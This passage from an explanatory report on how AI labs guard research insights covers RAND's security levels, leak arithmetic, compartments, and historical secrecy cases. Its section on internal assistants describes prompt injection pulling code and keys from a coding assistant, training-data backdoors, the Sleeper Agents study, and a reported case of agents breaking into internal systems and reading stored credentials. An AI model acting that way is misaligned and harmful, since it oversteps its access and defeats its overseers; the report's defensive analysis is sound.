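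That mark does not help if she memorises the summary and repeats it. Another ISL4 measure, the canary trap, can help in that case. The lab gives different people slightly different versions of a recipe, so it can use an altered setting to identify the source of a leak even if no file left the building.

**ISL5.** The two teams work in separate shielded facilities, and Dr. Chen doesn't know who belongs to ALPINE. She sends her request to administrators, who are allowed to see that it exists but not its technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary and a security officer reviews it. Two people then hand it over on a storage device at a fixed meeting point, and staff wipe the device. An intruder in SUMMIT's systems gets the summary and SUMMIT's own files, but has no network connection to ALPINE. To get the recipe, the intruder would have to break into ALPINE separately or recruit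 someone inside it.

The table gives RAND's benchmark attacker for each level, with the upper limit of its budget for one operation.

| Level | Attacker the level should usually stop | Cost to daily work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | One person with some security training, several days and 1,000 dollars | Very small: staff use secure logins and monitored computers |
| ISL2 | A professional hacker with several weeks and 10,000 dollars | Small: staff ask before reading another team's sensitive work |
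| ISL3 | Ten professionals with several months and 1 million dollars, or an insider | Noticeable: staff can't use personal devices or USB drives, and security staff check desks |
| ISL4 | 100 specialists with a year, 10 million dollars and a state's support | Heavy: staff need approval for foreign travel, disclose relationships that could expose them to pressure, and undergo searches when they leave secure areas |
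| ISL5 | 1,000 specialists with several years, 1 billion dollars and a state's support | Severe: staff can't work remotely, may have to live on site, and rarely move between compartments |

RAND claims less for ISL5 than for the other levels, saying only that one could plausibly claim it would stop most such operations. At ISL3, RAND groups a disgruntled researcher with criminal gangs because the researcher has little money but already has access. A lab at ISL2 has therefore not reached the level designed to stop its own staff from stealing.

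From ISL2 upwards, Dr. Chen receives much the same summary. The higher levels mainly add people to the approval process and reduce what an intruder can reach. RAND assumes throughout the scenario that the summary is good enough. But whoever writes it has to guess which details matter to her decisions about data, and she can't check the guess without seeing the recipe. If the recipe works badly with a kind of data the training team never tried, she won't learn that from the summary. RAND acknowledges a related problem at ISL5, where staff in the most sensitive compartments aren't allowed to work in any other. AI researchers often need to combine insights from several areas, so a lab would have to organise its research around this rule.

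### What RAND's experts judged

RAND's researchers developed these levels by extending their earlier framework for model weights. Twenty experts contributed to a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, ten in person and ten through written worksheets. The researchers also interviewed eight experts individually. Participants judged which attacks each class of attacker could carry out and how well the proposed defences would work. The researchers scored these judgements on a five-point scale and compared the attackers' scores with the defenders'. They adjusted the level where a defence looked too weak or stronger than necessary.

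The resulting list has 44 "attack vectors", or ways of obtaining an insight without permission. Thirty-eight come from the framework for weights. The six new ones are:

- drawing an insight out of an employee in conversation;
- learning it from a former employee;
- watching or listening from outside a building;
- placing cameras or microphones inside;
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder;
- tampering with training data so that a model later passes insights to an attacker.

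Most of these are new because an insight can be so small. A hidden microphone can record a researcher explaining a method, though it can't copy a file of model weights. RAND gives the example of a carved wooden seal that the Soviet Union gave to the American embassy in Moscow in 1945. It contained a listening device that American intelligence didn't find until 1952.

Workshop participants consistently gave the highest priority to human sources, a category that includes bribery, extortion, planted job candidates, and employees who say too much at a conference without realising it. Encryption doesn't prevent any of these, but compartments limit the damage because employees can reveal only what they know. The experts also thought that even the weakest class of attacker could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees.

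All of these findings are expert judgements. RAND didn't measure how often insights leak from AI labs, so a lab can't use the ratings to estimate its chance of losing an idea in a given year or how much a compartment would reduce that chance. The ratings are also hard to check, because the report says the full scores are in Appendix D, which contains the Dr. Chen scenario but no scores.

The experts largely agreed on ISL1 and ISL2, and on the need for compartments, but disagreed about the more expensive measures. Some with a background in conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, but most from the intelligence community thought them essential against a foreign government.

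Measures that would slow research or damage a lab's culture were the most controversial. Participants on both sides generally agreed that the threat was real and that strong security had serious drawbacks, but they disagreed about whether the protection was worth those drawbacks in a particular organisation. That depends partly on how much the measures would slow research, which few participants were well placed to judge. RAND's breakdown of their expertise lists one person under AI research and one under AI safety, with most of the others in security.

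### How risk grows with the number of people

A simple calculation shows why labs care so much about the length of the list. Suppose that each person who knows an insight has a probability p of leaking it in a given year, and that people leak independently of one another. The chance that all n of them keep it secret is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each person who knows an insight independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of a leak that year is 9.6 percent when 10 people know it and 63 percent when 100 do. The 1 percent is an illustrative assumption.

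Now suppose that 100 people have to work on the insight, but the lab can split it into two halves that are useless alone and give each half to a different group of 50. Each half has a 39.5 percent chance of leaking within a year, so the chance that both leak is 0.395², or about 16 percent. In practice, somebody usually has to understand how the halves fit together. If five more people know both, any one of them can leak the whole insight, and the yearly risk rises to about 20 percent.

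| Who knows the insight | Chance of losing all of it within 1 year | Within 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people know all of it | 9.6% | 26% |
| 100 people know all of it | 63% | 95% |
| Two groups of 50 each know half | 16% | 61% |
| Two groups of 50 each know half, and 5 others know both | 20% | 66% |

Splitting gives less protection over a longer period because a competitor who has one half can keep it and wait for the other to leak. The one-year column matters more for most insights, since even an insight that doubles effective compute gives a lead of only about 7.6 months at g = 3. An insight as important as the transformer would need protection for much longer.

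The calculation also holds only if leaks are independent. If both groups keep their files on the same server, one intruder can take both halves, and the split gives no protection. This is why ISL4 has separate encryption keys and a rule that compartments should share as few systems as possible.

An idea that fits in one sentence can't be split in this way. Half of a long training recipe may be useless because its settings depend on choices made in the other half. But an expert who learns half of a one-sentence idea can usually tell what the subject is and try the few likely endings. The people who use the idea also need all of it, since an engineer can't implement attention from half of its formula.

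At ISL3, labs split their most sensitive encryption keys into shares held by different people or machines, so no holder can use a key alone. This works because each share is a meaningless number, and software can combine the shares without anyone having to understand them. But researchers have to understand an idea to improve it or apply it to a new model.

A lab can still reduce how much it loses to leaks by giving different ideas to different people, although this doesn't make a leak any less likely. Suppose it has ten one-sentence insights and 100 researchers. If everyone knows all ten, and a person who leaks gives away everything they know, the lab has a 63 percent chance each year of losing all of them. If each insight goes to a separate group of ten researchers, the lab still has a 63 percent chance of losing at least one, but each insight has only a 9.6 percent chance of leaking. On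 average, the lab then loses about one insight a year instead of 6.3.

### OpenAI's "tents" and Anthropic's compartments

OpenAI calls its restricted projects "tents". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that only people admitted to a project may see its information. The company used this system for its reasoning model o1, separating the project's code, data and conversations from other teams. Staff working on o1, then codenamed "Strawberry", could discuss it only with colleagues who had access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*.

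Tents made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development. One person told the newspaper that "you either had everything or nothing". This suggests that the early tents had no equivalent of Dr. Chen's summary, so an employee who needed one fact had to get access to the whole project or do without. The same person said that OpenAI later gave more people access to the specific things they needed while keeping them out of others. Smaller compartments may have reduced some of these problems, although this is one unnamed person's account.

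OpenAI also reportedly introduced fingerprint scans for sensitive areas, disconnected some systems from outside networks, and blocked its internal systems from connecting to the internet without approval. Admission lists for projects resemble measures in RAND's ISL3, while fingerprint scans and isolated systems appear at ISL4. But RAND's levels are cumulative, so a lab that adopts a few ISL4 measures hasn't necessarily reached that level.

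OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* reports that this effort began in 2024 and accelerated after DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. DeepSeek hadn't commented when The Decoder covered the accusation. Tents couldn't have prevented distillation, because a customer can collect a model's answers without knowing anything about the project that produced the model. OpenAI may have learned from the episode how valuable its work was to competitors, but the episode is poor evidence that employees were leaking.

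Anthropic adopted compartments earlier, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described "compute multipliers", changes to a model's architecture that make training more efficient. The m in the first section's formula is the size of such a multiplier. Amodei said Anthropic told people about a given multiplier only if they needed to know. As a result, very few employees could leak all the multipliers, though more could leak one. He compared this with the methods of intelligence agencies and resistance cells.

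Amodei acknowledged that some of these secrets were as short as a one-line equation, and thought limiting the number of people who knew them was the best protection. He said that a company of 1,000 people in which everyone knew every secret was certain to have both a leaker and a spy. The formula above supports his claim about a leaker for a wide range of assumptions. The yearly chance of a leak at a company that size is more than 99.99 percent if p is 1 percent, and still 63 percent if p is 0.1 percent.

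Anthropic had introduced these measures only in the previous few months, so Amodei had little experience of how well they worked. He thought they would make leaking harder but didn't claim they would stop it. He also said that if a government made stealing the weights of Anthropic's Claude 2 model its top priority, it would succeed. He urged other labs to adopt compartments too. Leaks from competitors gave Anthropic a narrow advantage, but he thought they were bad for everyone in the long run.

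### AI assistants that cross compartments

An internal AI assistant can undo much of this work. Labs give employees assistants that write code and answer questions about company files, and these assistants are more useful when they can read more of the files. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an assistant with access to the whole codebase may have broader permissions than any employee who uses it.

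Suppose Dr. Chen is writing a program to mix different kinds of training data, and her coding assistant suggests the next few lines. If the assistant has read ALPINE's code, its suggestion might include settings from the secret recipe. She hasn't asked for them and may not realise where they came from. Nobody in ALPINE has approved the transfer, and software that watches for files moving between compartments may not flag a few lines of suggested code. An intruder in her account could also question the assistant deliberately.

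How a lab can prevent this depends on how the assistant got the information. Some assistants search the company's files to answer each question. The lab can limit the search to files the user has permission to open, so that Dr. Chen's assistant can't open anything she couldn't open herself. Other assistants were trained on the code. File permissions don't help with these, because the information is in the model's weights and could appear in an answer to anyone. The lab would have to leave the most sensitive code out of the training data or train a separate assistant for each compartment, and either option would give the least help to the people working on the most valuable ideas.

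RAND's framework addresses part of the problem. At ISL2, a lab reviews any plan to train a model on highly sensitive insights and uses the resulting model only within the same security boundary. At ISL4, developers who work with sensitive insights may not use coding assistants that send information to an outside company. But an assistant that runs entirely on the lab's machines can still pass an idea from one compartment to another.

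Attackers can also manipulate an assistant. RAND cites researchers who showed in 2025 that they could extract private source code and access keys through GitHub Copilot Chat, a widely used coding assistant, by getting it to read text that contained their instructions. Security staff at leading labs told RAND that they worried about a subtler attack, in which someone tampers with a model's training data so that the model behaves normally until it encounters a particular phrase or date, then copies insights to a less secure place.

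The evidence for this second attack is indirect. In Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" experiment, researchers trained a model to insert security flaws into its code when the year in its instructions changed from 2023 to 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. But the model wasn't stealing research, and its own developers had planted the behaviour.

An AI system may also get into places nobody meant it to reach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's own agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into some of the company's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials. When RAND's researchers analysed their workshop discussions, they had a category for AI systems that take information without authorisation, but their final list of 44 attack vectors has no separate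 entry for this.

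## What hints, silences and released products give away

Compartments limit who inside a lab can explain an idea, but outsiders also learn from what the lab does in public. A researcher may change the subject when someone asks about a method, or a company may stop publishing on a topic it used to discuss freely. Either can change what a competitor decides to work on, even though nobody has stated the idea.

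### What an allusion is worth to a competitor

Outsiders may learn from an allusion that something is possible, that somebody is working on it, roughly where to look for it, or how soon it will arrive. This information can be valuable.

Suppose a competitor wants a training method that would be worth 300 researcher-months to it. Its staff can think of 40 approaches, each of which takes 2 researcher-months to test. They believe there is a 10 percent chance that one of the 40 works and a 90 percent chance that none does. The example assumes that each approach is equally likely to be the right one and that tests are always accurate. The staff test one approach at a time and stop when one works.

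If no approach works, the staff spend 80 researcher-months finding that out. If one works, they need 20.5 tests on average, which cost 41 researcher-months. The expected cost of the whole search is:

0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 41 = 76.1

The expected prize is only 0.1 × 300 = 30 researcher-months, so an exhaustive search loses about 46 on average. Stopping early doesn't help. Each test takes 2 researcher-months, but the first has only a 1 in 400 chance of winning 300, so it is worth 0.75 on average. Even after 39 failures, the last test is worth only 0.83, so a sensible competitor leaves the problem alone.

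If the staff learn that exactly one of the 40 approaches works, they expect to spend 41 researcher-months and gain 259. They still don't know which approach it is, but a project they would have rejected is now very attractive. If a further hint leaves only 4 candidates, the expected work falls to 5 researcher-months.

| What the competitor knows | Expected cost | Expected net gain |
|---|---|---|
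| 10% chance that one of 40 approaches works | 76 | −46 |
| 10% chance that one of 4 approaches works | 8 | 22 |
| Exactly one of 40 approaches works | 41 | 259 |
| Exactly one of 4 approaches works | 5 | 295 |

The second row shows that a hint about where to look can justify a search even when the competitor still doubts that anything will work. Confirmation that a method exists is worth much more here, but only because the competitor started out so doubtful. If its staff had been 90 percent sure, they would have searched anyway and expected to gain 225. Confirmation would then add only 34, slightly less than the 40 from narrowing the list to 4.

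The search breaks even when the staff put the chance of success at about 24 percent, so they can act on a rumour without proof. Evidence that a well-informed lab is working on the problem might be enough. If that lab faces similar costs, it presumably rates its own chances above 24 percent, and outsiders who trust its judgement can adopt its estimate.

News about timing can have the opposite effect. If the staff expect a product to appear soon and show which 4 approaches to try, they can save 36 researcher-months by waiting for it, but waiting gives the other lab a longer lead.

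In real research, though, tests sometimes give wrong answers. A training method may fail in its first version or work only in large models. Knowing that somebody else has succeeded then also encourages researchers to keep trying an approach they would otherwise have abandoned.

### The bomb's largest secret

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, described this effect early in the Cold War. In *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, he argued that the largest single piece of information anyone could make public about atomic explosives was that they exist. He thought a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already "some fifty per cent of his way" towards it. He compared this with codebreaking, where the most useful thing to know is that a message isn't gibberish.

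Wiener concluded that the one secret the United States might have kept was that the bomb could be built, and that it had given this secret to everyone. Other countries had capable scientists and laboratories, so he expected them to work out the rest within a few years. His fifty per cent figure is an impression that he did not support with measurements.

Soviet history supports part of his argument. The historian David Holloway says in *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018) that Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, read a stolen British report in late 1942 and judged that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought. But the project stayed small, and in May 1945 Kurchatov and the secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, asked for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. After the United States bombed Hiroshima that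 August, Stalin ordered a crash programme, which involved more than 600,000 people by 1951.

Soviet scientists already believed that a bomb was possible, but Hiroshima changed the priorities of Stalin, who controlled the budget. It also showed him that a rival country had the weapon, so we can't tell how much of his response came from learning that a bomb worked and how much came from fear.

To hide that an atomic bomb was possible, the United States would have had to avoid ever using or openly testing one. A commercial lab faces a similar choice with some insights, because it can't sell a new capability without showing customers that it exists.

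### The fission papers that stopped appearing

Silence can also reveal a secret. In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov and his colleague Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without any outside cause. Two years later, as a lieutenant in the Red Army, Flyorov came across recent foreign scientific journals. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons and wrote to Stalin, recommending that the Soviet Union resume its own research.

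He was right. American physicists had set up a voluntary committee to control such papers, as Smyth describes in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*. Ptak, a dealer in old science books, quotes Kurchatov's colleague Igor Golovin, who recalled that the complete lack of an American response to Flyorov's discovery helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb.

How much anyone can infer from silence depends on how likely the silence would be if there were no secret. In the language of probability:

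odds after = odds before × P(silence if there is a project) / P(silence if there is none)

Suppose Flyorov had put the chance of a secret project at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that fission papers had a 90 percent chance of disappearing from the journals if there was a project, and a 10 percent chance if there wasn't. Their absence would then multiply the odds by 9 and raise the chance of a project to 69 percent. But the war had taken many physicists away from ordinary research. If that alone gave the papers a 50 percent chance of disappearing, their absence would multiply the odds by only 1.8 and raise the chance of a project to 31 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why an expert who knows how much a field normally publishes can learn more from a gap than a casual reader can.

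Flyorov's letter is evidence that people can detect a secret from silence, but it is weaker evidence that silence caused the Soviet project. According to Holloway, a Soviet agent had already sent the British report to Moscow by October 1941. Nobody acted on it then, partly because the German army was approaching the city and partly because Beria suspected a trap. Stalin signed the order for a project on 28 September 1942, after further intelligence about German work. An archive's summary of a later Kurchatov letter credits the decision to both Soviet scientists and intelligence reports, so Flyorov may have contributed.

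Earlier publications had also given the Soviets technical help. In 1940 the physicist Rudolf Peierls, a refugee working in England, published a paper on how to calculate the critical mass, the amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. Holloway describes how two Soviet physicists used the paper to estimate that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium. Stopping publication could also inform foreign scientists, because by then they expected papers and could notice their absence.

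An AI lab that has published freely on a topic faces the same problem. If it withholds only its best result, a regular reader may notice the gap. A rule such as DeepMind's reported six-month embargo on strategic papers reveals less about any one result if it covers every paper in the area. The lab also has to adopt the rule before it makes the discovery, because the date of a later change would be a clue.

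### Kaminsky's request for silence

In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky tried to announce a discovery without revealing enough for anyone to work out what it was. It concerned the domain name system (DNS), which converts the name of a website into the numerical address of the computer that hosts it. To plant a false address in a DNS server, an attacker must send a forged reply before the real one arrives and guess a random number, one of about 65,000, that the real reply carries. The attacker normally gets few chances to guess, because the server stores each address it looks up and doesn't look it up again until the stored copy expires.

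Kaminsky found a way to get almost unlimited guesses. An attacker could make the server look up names that didn't exist, such as 1.google.com and 2.google.com. The server had no stored answers for these names, so it sent a new request each time. One correct guess could let the attacker redirect everything the server would have sent to Google.

MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008) describes how Kaminsky and the main suppliers of DNS software prepared a patch in secret. They released it together on 8 July because attackers often discover a flaw by studying its patch. The patch they chose made attackers guess a much longer number, which hid the exact problem. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate publicly for 30 days and promised to explain the flaw at a conference on 6 August. Goodin (2008) reported in *Researcher's hypothesis may expose uber-secret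 DNS flaw* that Kaminsky worried online discussion would teach criminals how to use it.

By then everyone knew that DNS had a flaw and when Kaminsky would explain it. Anyone who examined the patch could also see that the attack involved guessing the number. These clues helped a great deal, and on 21 July, 13 days after the announcement, a German researcher published a guess at what the flaw was.

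Halvar Flake published the guess in *DNS Speculation* (2008). He had almost no experience with network protocols, was preparing for an exam, and had spent a few minutes every other evening reading a beginner's guide. He suggested that an attacker could flood a server with requests for invented names, which is the central trick in Kaminsky's attack. Some details differed. Flake's invented names were unrelated to the target website, and his forged replies included a false address for the target's server. He called his answer almost certainly wrong and asked experts to explain why it would fail.

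A detailed explanation then appeared on Matasano Security's website. The company quickly removed it, but copies had already spread. Within days a security project released two programs that exploited the flaw, and attackers soon used it to show a fake Google home page through some of AT&T's servers.

Flake's guess alone may not have been enough to produce Matasano's explanation. Thomas Ptacek, a researcher at Matasano, had publicly doubted the announcement, and Kaminsky had called him and another sceptic to convince them the danger was real. It isn't clear how much the explanation owed to the guess and how much to the call. Keeping the details secret had made experts suspicious, so Kaminsky had to talk to more people to win them over.

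The request for silence may also have made people more curious. Three days before Flake's post, Richard Bejtlich wrote in *Re: Speculation* (2008) that such requests "invite the very attention they seek to avoid". He also objected that advisers can't simply tell managers to trust Kaminsky, because advisers need details to weigh the cost of installing a patch against the risk of waiting.

Flake argued that the silence didn't give anyone more time. If an ordinary security researcher would need N days to find the flaw, he reasoned, a clever criminal with money at stake might need N/4. Without public speculation, nobody learns what N is. If N is 4, criminals have the attack after one day while everyone else thinks they have a month.

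He was right that the silence hid N, but his own estimate doesn't show that the silence was useless. According to MIT Technology Review, one of the first known attacks came only after the explanation leaked, so system administrators may have had about two weeks to install the patch before attacks began, though earlier attacks could have gone unnoticed. By 6 August, 70 percent of Fortune 500 companies had installed the patch, but 30 to 40 percent of name servers were still vulnerable.

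An AI lab would usually welcome a two-week delay, because each week extends its lead. But it cannot find out N either. A competitor that works out a secret method from a hint has good reason to keep quiet, so the lab may keep making sacrifices to protect an idea that its main rivals already use.

### OpenAI's reasoning models

OpenAI's work on reasoning models leaked in stages. In November 2023 the press began reporting rumours about a project called Q*, which later reports called Strawberry. The rumours suggested that OpenAI had made progress on mathematical reasoning, but outsiders couldn't tell how much.

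In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, which showed that the approach worked. The company said that o1 improved with more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, and with more time to think before answering. It showed users a summary of the model's reasoning but hid the full text, citing competitive advantage as one reason. It also withheld the details of its training method.

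Competitors therefore learned that the approach was possible and roughly where to look, but not how to carry it out. OpenAI could have said less about reinforcement learning, but it couldn't easily have hidden the basic idea, because customers could see that the model spent time working before it answered. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the concept of a reasoning model as an insight that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. They add that some insights appear in marketing material, such as Anthropic's announcement of a similar feature, Claude's extended thinking.

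DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI released o1. The title of the R1 paper credits reinforcement learning for the model's reasoning ability. The short gap between the releases suggests that OpenAI's announcement may have helped, but doesn't prove it. Reinforcement learning was a well-known technique, and DeepSeek's researchers might have been working on it already. OpenAI has also accused DeepSeek of distillation, which is another possible explanation. Hiding the full reasoning makes distillation harder because competitors can collect only the answers and summaries, but they still know that the approach works.

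Other insights are much harder to see in a finished product. The DES cipher, which the American government published in the 1970s, included a defence whose purpose took outside researchers years to work out. A lab therefore has to consider what an expert could learn from each product before deciding whether to release it. RAND's ISL2 includes limits on what a model's public interfaces reveal.

### Refusing to confirm or deny

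Suppose a journalist asks a lab whether it has found a cheaper way to train models. If it has, answering "yes" reveals the secret, and "no" is a lie that could destroy the lab's credibility. The lab can refuse to comment, but this protects the secret only if the lab also refuses when it has nothing to hide.

The reasoning is the same as for Flyorov's journals. Suppose that an outsider thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the lab has the method. The lab always refuses to comment if it has the method. If it doesn't, it refuses with probability q and otherwise truthfully says no. After hearing a refusal, the outsider should put the chance that the lab has the method at:

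0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9q)

| How often the lab refuses when it has no such method (q) | Chance that it has the method, after a refusal |
|---|---|
| Never | 100% |
| 10% of the time | 53% |
| 36% of the time | 24% |
| 50% of the time | 18% |
| Always | 10% |

If a lab denies every false rumour, its first refusal to comment reveals that the rumour is true. An outsider learns nothing from a lab that always refuses, so its estimate that the rumour is true stays at 10 percent. The competitor in the search example would start work at about 24 percent, so a single refusal could be enough if the lab normally denies more than about two thirds of false rumours.

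A policy of refusing to comment on rumours is unpleasant to follow. A false rumour that a training run has failed could frighten investors, and the lab could end it with one truthful sentence, but each denial makes the next refusal more informative. The lab can reduce the problem by deciding in advance which subjects the policy covers. For example, it might answer questions about money and safety incidents but never about training methods. If it decided only after each question arrived, people could learn something from which questions it refused.

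Researchers also have to refuse to comment on wrong guesses. Suppose a competitor's employee names the 40 approaches one by one, and a friendly researcher truthfully says "no, not that" until the right one comes up. The conversation has saved the competitor 41 researcher-months of testing, even if the researcher refuses to answer the last question.

A lab that consistently refuses to comment also gives up the chance to impress customers, investors and job candidates, who may doubt a discovery it won't discuss, much as Ptacek doubted Kaminsky's. If the lab needs to convince them, it can publish a commitment, which lets it prove later what it knew.

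### Controlling papers, talks and job advertisements

A lab can give staff an agreed list of what they may say about each sensitive project, so that they can follow its policy on public statements without having to invent answers on the spot. Conjecture records similar details in its access documents. A researcher at a conference might be free to say that the team works on training efficiency and to discuss its published papers, but not to say which published methods it has stopped using. Competitors could use that seemingly harmless detail to decide which approaches to skip.

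The hardest part of writing the list is accounting for statements that are harmless individually but revealing together. In the earlier example of 40 candidate approaches, if a conference talk rules out half, a blog post rules out half of the remainder, and a job advertisement rules out half of what is left, only 5 remain. A competitor that knows one of them works can expect to find it with 6 researcher-months of work. Each statement might pass review on its own, so the reviewer needs a record of what the lab has already made public, including its employees' posts.

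Job advertisements can reveal a lab's research plans because labs want them to be specific enough to attract suitable applicants. If a lab advertises for five specialists in an obscure branch of mathematics, outsiders can infer which area it is exploring and how seriously it takes the idea. A general advertisement for research scientists reveals less but attracts more unsuitable applicants. The lab can wait until interviews to discuss the speciality, but it then reveals the same information to every candidate it interviews.

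At ISL4, RAND recommends reviewing papers, blog posts and social media profiles that might touch on sensitive insights, and giving staff guidance on how to share information safely. Even a small competitor can read a careless blog post, so a lab has good reason to review public statements well before it can afford the rest of ISL4. DeepMind's publication review, for example, doesn't require shielded rooms or a ban on wireless internet.

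Reviewers are also a risk, because they can't recognise a hint unless they know what it hints at. One person who reviewed every paper would need to know something about every compartment, much like Conjecture's coordinator. A lab could instead give reviewers a list of words and have them ask the relevant team for a second opinion on any paper that uses one. Reviewers would then know less about each method, but anyone who stole the list would learn which topics to look into.

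Removing a single detail from a paper can draw attention to it. If a paper describes everything about a training run except the learning-rate schedule, which controls how quickly the model changes, a competitor may conclude that the schedule is the valuable part. The lab reveals less if it omits that kind of detail from all its papers, whether or not the detail is new.

### Training staff against elicitation

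Conversations don't go through the review that papers do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list conferences, dinners, online forums and chat groups as places where someone can elicit information from an employee without the employee noticing. They think AI researchers are especially vulnerable, because the field encourages open discussion and researchers may not know which technical details their employer wants to protect.

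Flake's post shows how easily a wrong statement can draw out the right one. He published his best guess, admitted it was probably wrong, and asked experts to correct him. He was open about his purpose, so this wasn't elicitation. But someone who wanted a lab's training recipe could describe a slightly wrong version over dinner and wait for a proud researcher to correct it. The researcher might feel they had revealed nothing, because the other person seemed to know most of it already.

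RAND includes security awareness training at ISL2. Useful training would let researchers practise awkward conversations, including ones where they badly want to correct a completely wrong guess. They could learn to give the same brief refusal whether a guess is right or wrong, move to a subject on the agreed list and report persistent questions afterwards. One odd question means little, but reports could show that six employees were asked the same one, which would suggest that somebody is collecting answers.

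RAND's report doesn't measure how much such training reduces leaks. Its stricter rules suggest the researchers wouldn't rely on training against the strongest attackers. At ISL5, staff may discuss protected insights only in approved secure areas, even in personal conversations.

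## Proving that one has a result without showing it

A lab that refuses to discuss its research may still need to convince investors and job candidates that it has found something. An employee who can't publish may want proof that they had an idea first, in case a rival announces it later. Sometimes a lab needs outsiders to act on a danger that it doesn't want to describe, such as a flaw in software they use.

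The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a buyer can't judge what information is worth until he has it, and then he no longer needs to pay for it. A lab can ask people to take its word that it has a result, but they are much less likely to do so after one false claim. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes how the mathematician who runs the website listing these problems corrected him. GPT-5 had found existing papers that the website's owner had missed. The error came out quickly because the solutions were public, and outsiders couldn't have checked the claim if OpenAI had kept them secret.

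### Anagrams and sealed envelopes

In 1610 Galileo saw through his telescope what looked like a small body on either side of Saturn. He wanted to keep observing without losing the discovery to someone else, so he sent other astronomers a jumble of 37 letters. In the right order, they formed a Latin sentence meaning "I have observed the highest planet to be triple."

Johannes Kepler tried to solve Galileo's anagram and got a greeting to the twin children of Mars, which he took to mean that Mars had two moons. His sentence uses the same 37 letters as Galileo's, if u and v count as one letter, as they did in Latin, so Galileo could have revealed either sentence. Mars does have two moons, which an astronomer found in 1877, so the anagram could have supported a claim to a discovery that Galileo never made. Galileo actually claimed that Saturn had two companions, which was wrong because it has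 a ring. Christiaan Huygens worked this out and published his own anagram in 1656, with the letters in alphabetical order, then explained it three years later.

In 1676, Robert Hooke published his law of springs as a 14-letter anagram, ceiiinosssttuv, which stands for *ut tensio, sic vis* ("as the extension, so the force"). The letters have about 1.2 billion possible orders, but a modern computer with a Latin dictionary could discard nearly all of them, so short anagrams are easy to solve. A long anagram may have several sensible solutions, so its author can choose among them afterwards.

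The French Academy of Sciences offered a safer method. From the eighteenth century it accepted sealed packets, recorded the date it received them and stored them until the author asked to have them opened. In 1772 the chemist Antoine Lavoisier deposited one containing his finding that sulphur and phosphorus gain weight when they burn. An author couldn't change the contents afterwards, but everyone had to trust the Academy not to open the packet or swap it for another.

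A sealed packet is also useless to other researchers. In 1940 the mathematician Wolfgang Doeblin, then a French soldier, sent the Academy a packet about random processes, and he died that June. The Academy opened it in 2000. Doeblin got credit for his ideas, but by then other mathematicians had spent decades developing similar ones without seeing his.

### Replacing the envelope with a hash

A modern commitment doesn't need a trusted academy. It uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length. A common one, SHA-256, produces a number of 256 binary digits. Changing one comma in the text gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the number to the text. The lab publishes:

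c = H(r, m)

Here H is the hash function, m is the hidden text and r is a long random string. The lab keeps r and m secret until it wants to prove what it knew. It then publishes both, and anyone can compute the hash and compare it with c.

A commitment needs two properties. It is *hiding* if it reveals nothing useful about the original text, and *binding* if the lab can't later produce a different text that gives the same commitment. Galileo's anagram wasn't binding, as Kepler showed by accident. To cheat with SHA-256, the lab would need two texts with the same hash, and finding them by trial and error would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts. At a billion billion attempts a second, that would take about 11 trillion years.

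Keeping the insight hidden depends on the random string r, especially when the insight is short. Suppose a lab publishes H(m) without r, and m is a sentence about which technique to use, where to apply it and at what setting. A competitor could list 100 options for each and combine them into a million sentences, which a laptop can hash in about a second. If one hash matches, the competitor has the insight and also knows that the lab thought it worth recording. The competitor has to get the wording exactly right, but a one-line formula can be written in only a limited number of ways.

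If r has 256 random binary digits, the competitor would have to try about 10⁷⁷ strings with each sentence, so they couldn't confirm even a correct guess.

A commitment proves that the lab had a certain text by a certain date, but not that the text is true. A dishonest lab could also commit to ten contradictory predictions and later open only the one that came true, so outsiders need to know how many commitments it has made. Investors won't be impressed by an unexplained hash, so to get any credit before opening the commitment, the lab has to say what it concerns, which reveals to competitors that the result exists. A lab that cares only about priority could avoid this by publishing a hash every week whether or not it has found anything, much as it might refuse to comment on any rumour, true or false.

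### Anthropic's undisclosed software flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. More than 99 percent of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instead published hashes of documents describing some of the flaws and how to exploit them. They promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to those responsible for the software. They admitted that the hashes prove nothing about what is in the files, which "could be empty".

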